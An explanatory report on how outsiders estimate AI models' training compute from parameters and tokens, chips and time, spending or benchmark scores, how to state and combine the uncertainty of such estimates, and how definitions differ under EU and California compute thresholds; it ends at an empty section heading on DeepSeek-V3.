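# Combining Training Compute Estimates and Stating Their Uncertainty

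## What training compute is and the four ways to estimate it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The European Union's AI Act has a slightly wider definition, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Training a small language model takes roughly 10^22 FLOP, and the largest models take well over 10^25. People write these figures in powers of ten, often shortening 8.1 × 10^21 to 8.1e21.

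FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second, and "FLOPS" is used for both. Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiply-adds, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Epoch AI keeps the main public database of training compute figures, and its guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, counts each multiply-add as two FLOP because chip makers usually do so when they state a chip's speed. Some software for measuring a network's operations counts it as one, which halves the total.

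Training compute matters because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, long before anyone can test the finished model. The EU and California have both set legal thresholds based on training compute. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, EU regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 places obligations on developers of general-purpose models above 10^26 operations, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

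Developers know their own training compute figures or could easily work them out, but they mostly keep them private. According to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training durations for several of their most resource-intensive recent models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores 14 companies on what they disclose, credits only IBM and Writer with publishing the compute of their final training runs.

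Developers of openly released models disclose training compute a little more often, but still rarely. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases with downloadable weights and found that two fully disclosed final-training compute. Some of the others gave chip-hours or a compute budget, but not enough detail to meet the standard. Disclosure can also decline from one version to the next, as it did when OLMo 2 met the standard and its successor, OLMo 3, did not. But 37 of the 41 disclosed the size of their training data, and anyone can count the parameters in public weights, so an outsider usually has enough information to make a decent estimate for an open model. For closed models, outsiders lack these figures and have to work from evidence about chips, spending or test scores.

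Epoch AI's public database collects much of this work and covers more than 3,500 models, going back to 1950. Its staff copy the compute figure from a publication where they can and estimate it otherwise. Each entry has notes on the method and a label for how far off the figure might be. Stanford HAI draws its compute charts from this database, so two published figures that agree may well both come from it.

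### Parameters and tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, usually a word or part of one. The parameter-token estimate needs only these two counts:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, using each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so N parameters require about 2N FLOP. In each layer, the backward pass computes how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which is needed to adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to continue the calculation in the previous layer. Each of these two computations takes about as many FLOP as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about 4N, for a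 total of 6N per token. Adjusting the parameters takes little compute by comparison because it happens only once for a large batch of tokens.

For example, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 8e9 × 36e12 = 1.7e24 FLOP. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, gives the same figure. Tokens count each time the model trains on them, so a dataset of 10 trillion tokens used twice counts as 20 trillion.

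The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, called "experts". Active parameters are the ones used to process a given token, and the rest add no arithmetic for that token. If a model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens, the correct estimate is 6 × 5e10 × 2e13 = 6e24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give 1.2e26 FLOP, which is twenty times too high and would wrongly put the model above both legal thresholds.

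The formula leaves out part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in a text, and that part grows with the length of the text. It also assumes that every token gets both a forward and a backward pass. When a model generates text during training, as in reinforcement learning, generation uses only forward passes, at about 2N per token. Researchers still use the formula because it is convenient. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses it to compare models and describes the result as an estimate rather than a measured total.

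### Chips and time

The hardware-time estimate ignores what is inside the model and looks at the machines:

Training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the maximum speed listed in the manufacturer's specifications. It depends on the number format, since a chip processes shorter, less precise numbers faster. Nvidia's H100, for instance, peaks at close to 1e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers.

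No training run keeps its chips at peak speed, because the chips have to wait for data from memory or from other chips, and some calculations can't begin until others have finished. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the database, puts it at around 30–50% for typical large runs.

The worked example there is ImageGPT, an image-generating model from OpenAI. OpenAI's blog post stated that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days of work for a single Nvidia V100 chip, or one day for 2,500 of them. The post left out the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, on the grounds that a major company was training the model in 2020, and the V100's peak speed in that format is 125e12 FLOP/s. It also assumed a utilisation of 0.3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

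2,500 × 86,400 × 125e12 × 0.3 = 8.1e21 FLOP

Only the chip-days came from OpenAI. The peak speed came from a specification sheet and depended on a guess about the number format, and the utilisation was also a guess.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of chips and the time needed to reach the legal thresholds. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so 10,000 of them would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take 100,000.

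Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design and data when it has enough information, because hardware estimates usually involve an assumption about utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a developer reporting to a regulator can measure its own utilisation, while an outsider has to guess it. The hardware method also lets the developer report compute without revealing the model's architecture or dataset size.

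### Money

Sometimes the only public fact about a training run is what it cost. The cost estimate turns money into chip-hours and then carries on as before:

Chip-hours = money spent on training ÷ price of one chip-hour

Training compute ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Suppose a developer spent $50 million on a training run, using H100s at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. That buys 25 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the compute is 25e6 × 3,600 × 1e15 × 0.4 = 3.6e25 FLOP. In a real case, the estimator must find out or guess the price, in addition to everything the hardware-time formula needs. The estimator must also check that the money went on this run, and not on salaries, failed experiments or buying chips that will be used for years.

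Lawmakers have also linked money to compute. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at the average market price of cloud compute. Under the assumptions above, $100 million buys 7.2e25 FLOP, which is fairly close to the bill's compute threshold. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission treat estimated training cost and time as indications of compute when it considers whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, according to the criteria reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

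### Benchmark scores

When a developer has revealed nothing about a model's size, data, chips or budget, outsiders can still test the model or use the scores its developer advertises. Scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, tend to rise with training compute along an S-shaped curve. They rise slowly at first, while models are mostly guessing, then steeply, then slowly again when few questions are left that models get wrong. To make a benchmark estimate, outsiders use this curve to infer a model's training compute from its score.

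Epoch AI collects models with known compute and their scores on many benchmarks. It fits a curve to each benchmark's scores and finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model whose compute is unknown. To check the method, it holds back some scores and sees whether the fitted values remain reasonable without them. It then includes any other evidence about the developer's resources in the overall estimate.

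A simple curve of this kind, solved for compute, is:

log10(training compute) = m + (1/s) × ln((score − floor) / (ceiling − score))

Here "floor" is the score from pure guessing, "ceiling" is the best possible score, m is the base-10 logarithm of the compute at which the curve is halfway between them, and s is the curve's steepness. For example, suppose an invented benchmark of four-option questions has a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100%, m = 24.5 and s = 1.5. A model that scores 80% has log10(training compute) = 24.5 + ln(55/20)/1.5 = 25.17, or about 1.5e25 FLOP. Near the ceiling, small differences in score change the estimate a lot. On this curve, a score of 95% corresponds to 1.8e26 FLOP and 97% to 4.2e26 FLOP, so a two-point increase in score more than doubles the estimate.

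This method estimates the compute that developers in the comparison group would have needed to reach that score. A developer with better data or training methods could have reached it with less. Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by choosing comparison models of similar efficiency. For leading language models from 2024, it used only comparison models that were about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more efficient. It also warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

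### Why the errors are factors

Every formula above except the benchmark curve only multiplies and divides its inputs, so an error in one input multiplies the whole result. If an estimator assumes a utilisation of 0.3 and the true value is 0.45, the estimate is too low by a factor of 1.5, whatever the size of the run. The shortfall would be about 4e21 FLOP for ImageGPT, but 2.5e25 FLOP, thousands of times larger, for a run estimated at 5e25. The benchmark estimate behaves similarly because its formula gives the logarithm of compute, and an error in the logarithm becomes a factor in the compute itself.

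A factor range therefore describes the uncertainty better than a plus-or-minus amount, which can include impossible values. For example, "5e24 plus or minus 1e25" allows for negative compute. A factor range is written ×/÷ k and runs from the central value divided by k to the central value times k. In this report, it holds 90% of the probability unless stated otherwise. An estimate of 5e24 FLOP ×/÷ 3 runs from 1.7e24 to 1.5e25, which includes the EU's threshold of 10^25.

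Factors are easier to handle on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding. The two legal thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26, have base-10 logarithms of 25 and 26, so they are one unit apart. One unit is a factor of ten, or an order of magnitude. A factor of 3 is a distance of 0.48 anywhere on the scale, so the lopsided range from 1.7e24 to 1.5e25 becomes symmetric, with 0.48 on either side of the centre.

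The usual assumption is that the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve around the estimate, which makes the value itself log-normal. There is a decent reason for this. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent errors tend towards a bell curve. It's a rougher approximation when a single guess dominates. Sigma is the standard deviation of that bell curve, in base-10 logarithmic units. Since 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, a 90% factor range converts to sigma as follows:

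Sigma = log10(k) / 1.645

For ×/÷ 3, sigma is 0.477 / 1.645 = 0.29. One sigma either way is then a factor of 10^0.29, or about 1.95, and roughly two-thirds of the probability lies inside it. For a central estimate of 5e24 FLOP, the conversion works out like this:

| 90% factor range | Distance on the log scale | Sigma | Range around 5e24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×/÷ 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 2.5e24 to 1.0e25 |
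| ×/÷ 3 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 1.7e24 to 1.5e25 |
| ×/÷ 10 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 5.0e23 to 5.0e25 |

Epoch AI writes "±3x" where the table has ×/÷ 3. Both mean a range from a third of the value to three times it, although "±" normally indicates addition and subtraction.

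## Put an error range on each estimate

Almost all the error in a compute estimate comes from its inputs. An estimator therefore gives each input an error range, expressed as a factor, that is narrow for a published figure and wide for a guess, and then works out how much those errors could change the estimate.

### Parameters and tokens

The formula itself adds little error. Erben and colleagues compared it with a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. The formula gave 3.8e25 FLOP and the detailed count gave 4.06e25, a difference of about 6%. The formula leaves out part of the attention computation, but this had little effect here because Meta trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and texts of 131,000 tokens made up only about 5% of the training. The formula would be less accurate for a model trained mainly on texts above 100,000 tokens.

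The formula is also less accurate when developers freeze part of an existing model while adding a new ability, such as reading images. A frozen parameter needs about four FLOP per token instead of six, so the formula can overstate the compute for that stage of training by up to half. If the parameter and token counts are both published and none of these complications apply, ×/÷ 1.2 is a cautious range.

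For a closed model, the error comes from the counts of active parameters and training tokens. If each count is accurate to within ×/÷ 2, the compute estimate is accurate to about ×/÷ 2.7, by a rule explained below. Leaked figures need particular care because they may give a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters but not its active ones, or a dataset's size but not the number of times the model trained on it.

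### Chips and time

Outsiders nearly always have to guess utilisation. Epoch AI's typical range is 30–50%, or 39% ×/÷ 1.3. Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20–60%, or 35% ×/÷ 1.7. The narrower range suits a large run by an experienced developer on well-understood chips, and the wider one is safer for anything else. There is little evidence behind either range. When Epoch AI analysed what drives the growth of training compute, only 22 of the models in its analysis had utilisation estimates.

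The type of chip and the type of training both change the figure. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15–35% for two Chinese developers, reasoning that the H800 chip has the H100's peak speed but moves data more slowly. Reinforcement learning uses a smaller share of the chips' peak speed because much of it is text generation. For that stage, Denain and Wu give 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. The midpoints of those ranges on a log scale are 10% and about 3%, so the choice between them changes the compute estimate by a factor of about three.

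Even a published utilisation figure can mislead, because developers measure utilisation in two ways. For Google's PaLM model, SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* lists a "model" utilisation of 46.2% and a "hardware" utilisation of 57.8%. The hardware figure includes calculations that the chips repeat to save memory. Using it to estimate the operations the model's design requires gives an answer about 25% too high.

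Guessing wrong between 8-bit and 16-bit training puts the estimate off by a factor of two. The error can be larger on older chips. The MedBERT paper reports training a medical language model for a week on one V100, but it does not report the number format or whether the training used the chip's fast matrix units. Epoch AI estimates that these missing details could change the compute by a factor of four.

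The remaining inputs are the chip count and the duration. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and an outside estimate. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. These limits are 10th and 90th percentiles, so each range holds 80% of the probability. Multiplying the width of an 80% range on the log scale by 1.28 gives a 90% range. The chip count is then 63,000 ×/÷ 1.8 and the duration is 122 days ×/÷ 1.5.

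With no evidence about duration, the estimator has to use a typical value, which depends on the comparison group. Erben and colleagues say that leading models usually train for two to four months. An earlier study, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), replaced missing durations with 33 days, the median in its dataset, which ended in 2023. Using 33 days for a current leading model would probably make the estimate two or three times too low. Chip failures hardly matter. During Llama 3's training a chip failed about every three hours, and this lowered utilisation by an estimated 1%.

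### Money

A cost estimate introduces two inputs, the price of a chip-hour and the sum spent, and the price is the smaller source of error. Epoch AI's 80% range for renting an H100 in 2024 was $1.50 to $3, or ×/÷ 1.6 as a 90% range. List prices tend to be too high, since Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes and found that large customers can pay substantially less. Dividing the sum spent by a list price that is too high gives too few chip-hours and too little compute.

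Developers who own their chips don't pay rent, so Cottier and colleagues estimated their costs by adding the value the hardware loses during the run (the amortised cost) to the cost of energy. Cloud prices gave costs about twice as high on average. For OPT-175B, a Meta model, the training log gives 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million, while Cottier and colleagues' amortised method gives only $700,000. Anyone who divided the reported $1.98 million by the amortised price per chip-hour would overstate the compute by a factor of 2.8. Using the cloud price would have led to an error of only a factor of 1.3.

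What the sum covers can matter much more:

- **Buying the chips.** Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the run itself cost $40 million. Confusing the two makes the compute twenty times too high.
- **Developing the model.** Experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning bring the total compute for one model to between 1.2 and 4 times the final run, with a median of 2.2.
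- **All research and development.** Denain and Wu found that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. A company's annual R&D compute budget is therefore four to ten times what its final runs cost.

Even vague statements from a developer can be enough to estimate a range for training compute. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars to train" and would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model. Epoch AI used comments like this to estimate that training took between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP, with a central value of 3.4e25.

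The inputs below are illustrative, but they give a similar range:

| Input | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | $40 million | $80 million |
| Price of an H100-hour | $4 | $2 |
| Chip-hours | 10 million | 40 million |
| Peak speed | 1e15 FLOP/s (16-bit) | 2e15 FLOP/s (8-bit) |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% |
| Training compute | 1.1e25 FLOP | 1.4e26 FLOP |

The low end, 1.1e25, matches Epoch AI's. The high end is above 1.0e26, which Anthropic's other remark seems to rule out, so we lower it to 1.0e26. The midpoint on the log scale is the square root of the product of the two ends. That gives 3.3e25, about the same as Epoch AI's central value, with a range of ×/÷ 3.

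The estimate depends heavily on what "a few tens" means. If it could mean $20 million, the low end falls to 5.4e24. The sentence also doesn't make clear whether Anthropic was counting experiments.

### Benchmark scores

With the other three methods, an estimator can build a range from the inputs. This doesn't work for a benchmark estimate, because most of its error comes from differences between developers that outsiders can't see. But the method can be tested on models whose compute is public, and Epoch AI did this with leave-one-out cross-validation. It removed one model at a time from the data, fitted the curves to the others, estimated the missing model's compute from its scores, and compared the estimate with the true figure. Each estimate was the median across all the benchmarks for which the model had scores.

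Epoch AI also removed the three Llama 3 models together. Models from one family share data and methods, so leaving two in makes the third easier to estimate. The last column below is the ratio of the larger figure to the smaller.

| Held-out model | True compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 too high |
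| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 too high |
| Llama 3 405B alone | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 1.5 too low |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 2.1 too low |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 too high |
| Llama 3 family: 405B | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 too high |

The mean error of the benchmark estimates is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. A 90% range on a benchmark estimate therefore has to be about ×/÷ 5. A range of ×/÷ 2.2 would be too narrow, because two of the seven errors are larger than that. Five of the seven estimates are too high, but seven cases are too few to justify a correction.

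Some of the error comes from small differences in benchmark scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Epoch AI found that scores rise by around 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. A score that is three points too high will therefore raise the compute estimate by a factor of about 1.8. Taking the median over many benchmarks reduces this error.

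Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in training methods and data, makes a newer model look larger than it is on a curve fitted to older models. If the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of g each year, the estimate for a model t years newer than the comparison group will be g^t times too high. Assuming a threefold improvement each year, a six-month gap inflates the estimate by a factor of about 1.7.

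The true rate is disputed. A LessWrong post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, argues for far faster progress in matching capabilities that other models have already reached. One of its checks gives a high-end figure of 44-fold a year, which would inflate the same estimate by a factor of 6.6. Even the modest rate shows why Epoch AI gave no benchmark estimate for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models Epoch had estimated this way.

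Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes a case in which estimating compute from model scores would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. GPT-5 was the stronger model, so its scores would have suggested that it used more compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI also left out reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. This extra computation raises their scores without adding to their training compute, so a curve fitted to ordinary models would overestimate how much training compute they used. Epoch AI argued only that OpenAI probably built these models on something at least as capable as GPT-4o, and it listed them as above 10^25 FLOP without giving a specific estimate.

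Video models have few shared benchmarks, but Sora's training compute can be estimated by comparison with Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's Sora produced better results and OpenAI had more computing power, so Sora probably used more than 10^25 FLOP. This kind of argument can support a claim that a model exceeded a threshold, but it gives no error range.

### Adding errors in squares

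Suppose an estimator's 90% ranges are ×/÷ 1.3 for the chip count, ×/÷ 1.5 for the duration and ×/÷ 1.3 for the utilisation. Multiplying the three factors gives ×/÷ 2.5, the worst case, in which every input is at the end of its range and all the errors push the result the same way. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three inputs are above the top of their ranges is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000.

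Usually an overestimate of one input partly cancels an underestimate of another. For independent errors, the variances add up, a variance being the square of a standard deviation. Since sigma is proportional to log10(k), the same holds for the squared logarithms of 90% factor ranges:

log10(k) = √( log10(k₁)² + log10(k₂)² + log10(k₃)² + … )

| Input | 90% factor range | log10(k) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
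| Chip count | ×/÷ 1.3 | 0.114 | 0.013 |
| Duration | ×/÷ 1.5 | 0.176 | 0.031 |
| Utilisation | ×/÷ 1.3 | 0.114 | 0.013 |
| Whole estimate | ×/÷ 1.7 | 0.239 | 0.057 |

The result is a 90% range of ×/÷ 1.7. The stacked range of ×/÷ 2.5 would hold about 99.5% of the probability, so calling it a 90% range overstates the uncertainty.

Squaring gives the largest error most of the weight. Here, learning the exact utilisation would narrow the range only from ×/÷ 1.7 to ×/÷ 1.6, while learning the exact duration would narrow it to ×/÷ 1.45. It therefore makes sense to spend research time mainly on the most uncertain input.

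Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5 give a more realistic example. The inputs are 63,000 H100s ×/÷ 1.8, 122 days ×/÷ 1.5 and a utilisation of 39% ×/÷ 1.3. Assuming 16-bit numbers, the estimate is 2.6e26 FLOP ×/÷ 2.1, or 1.2e26 to 5.5e26.

The same sum-of-squares rule would shrink the illustrative range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to ×/÷ 1.9, from the ×/÷ 3.7 obtained by multiplying the error factors of its four inputs. The wider range is still better because the inputs were rough guesses about a vague phrase, and nobody established that each input's range held 90% of the probability.

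### Monte Carlo simulation

Adding in squares is a shortcut for inputs that are independent, roughly log-normal and multiplied together, but Monte Carlo simulation works without those conditions. The estimator describes each input as a probability distribution. A program as simple as a spreadsheet then picks a random value for each input, calculates the training compute, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median result is the central value, and the range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results.

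Denain and Wu used 50,000 draws to convert training compute into dollars, with log-normal distributions for utilisation and the price of a chip-hour. Cottier and colleagues used normal distributions for utilisation and the rate at which hardware loses value, and log-normal ones for everything else. Their range for the true amortised cost of models trained on ordinary graphics chips was 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. This range is slightly lopsided even on a log scale, which the shortcut cannot reproduce.

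For a simple hardware-time estimate, the shortcut takes a minute and gives nearly the same answer as the simulation. Simulation is worth the extra work in a few situations.

A single bell curve can misrepresent the uncertainty when an input is skewed or either-or. If a developer might have used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, the compute is either one figure or twice that figure. When the other errors are small, the results form two humps, and a single bell curve would peak in the gap between them.

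Another is a hard limit, such as the fact that utilisation can't exceed 100% or that a run can't start before its chips arrive. The Claude example has a limit too. If the illustrative range before the cut, 1.1e25 to 1.4e26, is treated as a 90% range, about 12% of the draws are above 10^26. If Anthropic's remark rules those out, the simulation discards them. This lowers the whole distribution, not just its top end, and leaves a central value of 3.5e25 and a 90% range of 1.0e25 to 8.5e25.

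Inputs can also depend on one another. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* reports Epoch AI research showing that utilisation on the same hardware tends to fall as models grow. A higher chip count therefore tends to come with lower utilisation, so the two errors partly cancel. In the example with three inputs, a correlation of −0.5 between chip count and utilisation narrows the range from ×/÷ 1.7 to ×/÷ 1.6, and a correlation of +0.5 widens it to ×/÷ 1.8. These changes are small, but they grow when the dependent inputs are the most uncertain ones.

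Dependence matters more when an estimate covers several models. Denain and Wu drew one utilisation and one price each time and applied them to every model, because they thought both depended mainly on market conditions. Separate draws would have let high values for some models cancel low values for others, making the total look more certain than it was.

Some estimates add the compute from separate training stages. When estimating OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that training the o-series reasoning models took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training their base models. The total for each model is the sum of the two stages. Adding the squares of the errors on the log scale works only when quantities are multiplied, but a simulation can add the two compute figures in every draw.

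### Stated ranges are usually too narrow

This arithmetic relies on the input ranges, and people are bad at setting them. When people in experiments give ranges they are 90% sure contain the answer, the ranges typically contain it about half the time, with results between 30% and 60% across studies (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008, *Overconfidence in interval estimates*).

Expertise doesn't prevent overconfidence. McKenzie and colleagues gave 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert on one half. The experts' ranges had midpoints closer to the truth but were also narrower, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

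*Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, offers one explanation. The people studied had a fairly good sense of how much real values vary, but failed to allow for not knowing where the distribution lies. Someone estimating compute would make the same mistake if they allowed for utilisation between 30% and 50% but forgot that the reported chip count might be for a different model.

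The correction for typical overconfidence is large. On a bell curve, the middle 50% of the probability takes up only 41% of the width of the middle 90%, so someone whose "90%" ranges contain the truth half the time would have to make them about 2.4 times as wide on the log scale. Soll et al. similarly found that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. Correcting for that means making the range 2.5 times as wide, which turns ×/÷ 1.7 into ×/÷ 3.8.

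That is probably too harsh for a well-documented input, such as a published chip count. It's a sensible starting point for an input that rests on judgement, and the estimator should widen that input's range before combining it with the others.

It also helps to use Haran's method, which divides the full range of possible values into intervals and asks for the probability of each. The method reduced the bias and sometimes eliminated it. For training compute, the intervals could each be half an order of magnitude wide, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, with one more at each end for values outside that range. Having to assign a probability to values above 10^26.5 FLOP makes them harder to ignore.

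Asking a language model for the range doesn't solve this problem. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues asked several models questions that call for an answer to the nearest power of ten. The models' 99% ranges contained the true answer only 65% of the time on average. Asking for a higher confidence level barely helped. GPT-4o mini's 90% ranges contained the true answer 63% of the time, and its 99% ranges 64% of the time. These were small models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

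Epstein and colleagues fixed most of the problem by checking the ranges against questions with known answers and widening them by the size of the misses. Human estimators can do the same with models whose compute is public, estimating each one before looking up the answer. If new cases resemble the old ones, a range set by the largest of n errors contains the true value at least n/(n+1) of the time, so a 90% range needs at least nine cases. Epoch AI's leave-one-out table has seven cases, and the largest error is a factor of 4.6, so dividing and multiplying an estimate by 4.6 gives an 87.5% range. That percentage is optimistic, because four of the seven cases are Llama 3 models, and the closed models that need benchmark estimates may differ from all seven.

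## Check that the estimates measure the same thing and are independent

Two estimates of a model's training compute can differ because they count different things. One may cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, while the other also includes every later stage. Estimates can also agree because they start from the same leaked chip count, even if that count is wrong. An estimator should check for both problems before combining estimates.

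### What each figure counts

The main differences in definition are below, with their sizes where there is evidence.

| Difference in what the figure counts | Size of the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Pre-training only, or later training too | Later training adds about 1% to 25% |
| Final run only, or failed runs and experiments too | Factor of 1.2 to 4 |
| Base model's compute included or left out | Factor of 5 for DeepSeek-R1, about 100 for light fine-tuning |
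| Multiply-adds counted as one operation or two | Factor of 2 |
| Generation of synthetic data included or left out | Factor of 1.3 in the example below |
| Calculations repeated to save memory | Factor of 1.25 for PaLM |

The figures for later training come from Erben and colleagues. They estimate that ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, they estimate that later training took about 20% of the total compute, equal to 25% of the pre-training compute. Some stages are small enough to ignore. One round of preference training on Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama, took about 5e20 FLOP, compared with 4e25 for the original model.

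An estimate that leaves out the base model will be too low. Based on the same shares, counting only R1's own training stage would give a fifth of the true total, and counting only the fine-tuning of Llama would give about a hundredth.

Synthetic data is text that a model generates for use in training. Suppose a developer trains a model with N active parameters on D tokens, a tenth of them synthetic. A model of the same size generated the synthetic data, and the developer kept one in ten of the tokens it produced. At 2N FLOP per generated token, generation took 2N × 10 × 0.1D = 2ND FLOP, which adds a third to the 6ND FLOP of training. A larger generating model would add more. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reports both training compute and the total including generation for its experiments. Several of its runs used the same training compute,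 10^22 FLOP, but have different totals because their data mixtures differ.

The gap can be large when a model generates its own training data by search. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4e13 FLOP to generate each move and 1e11 FLOP to train on it, according to Erben and colleagues. An estimate that left out generating the moves would be over 500 times too low.

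### Three definitions side by side

Anyone comparing published figures is likely to encounter the definition behind Epoch AI's database and the one in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets "cumulative" training compute in the AI Act. Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower definition. A dash in the table means Epoch AI's estimation guide has no rule on the point.

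| Compute spent on | Epoch AI | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning | Recorded separately | Counted | Counted |
| A base model whose weights the model reuses | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | – | Counted unless the data is public | Not counted if other models could reuse the data |
| Exploratory experiments | – | Not counted | Not counted |
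| Training a separate reward model | – | Not counted | Usually not counted |

All three definitions count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

Definitions of training compute differ most on synthetic data. The European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. Compute for a synthetic-data experiment that fails completely doesn't count, because the experiment informed people without improving the model. Compute used to generate data that anyone can download doesn't count either, so two models trained on identical text can have different cumulative compute if one developer generated the text privately and the other downloaded it.

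Erben and colleagues would count only compute tied to updating the final model's parameters. This includes compute used to generate data that depends on the model's current state, such as AlphaGo Zero's moves, but excludes compute used to generate data that a developer could reuse for another model. They argue that reusable synthetic data resembles text written by people, and that auditors would struggle to tell which model produced it. They acknowledge that the AI Act's recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, which is awkward for their proposal.

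Estimates can also differ when a model combines several others. Suppose a developer takes ten models, each trained with 1e25 FLOP, and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest model's training compute, which is 1e25 FLOP. The Commission's rule counts the compute used to train all the reused weights, which gives 1e26 FLOP.

Even "training compute according to the guidelines" is ambiguous. The European Commission uses the cumulative definition to assess whether a model poses systemic risk, but for other general-purpose models it counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates.

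The estimator should choose the definition that fits the purpose and convert every estimate to it, which is easy when the figures are broken down by stage. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, follows the Commission's hardware method and gives a separate figure for each stage. During reinforcement learning, another 32 chips ran a model that scored the answers. *Thomson* counts these chips as a separate block, so a reader using a narrower definition can subtract their compute. When a developer publishes only a total, the estimator has to widen the error range to cover the stages the total might include.

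### Checking DeepSeek-V3 with implied utilisation

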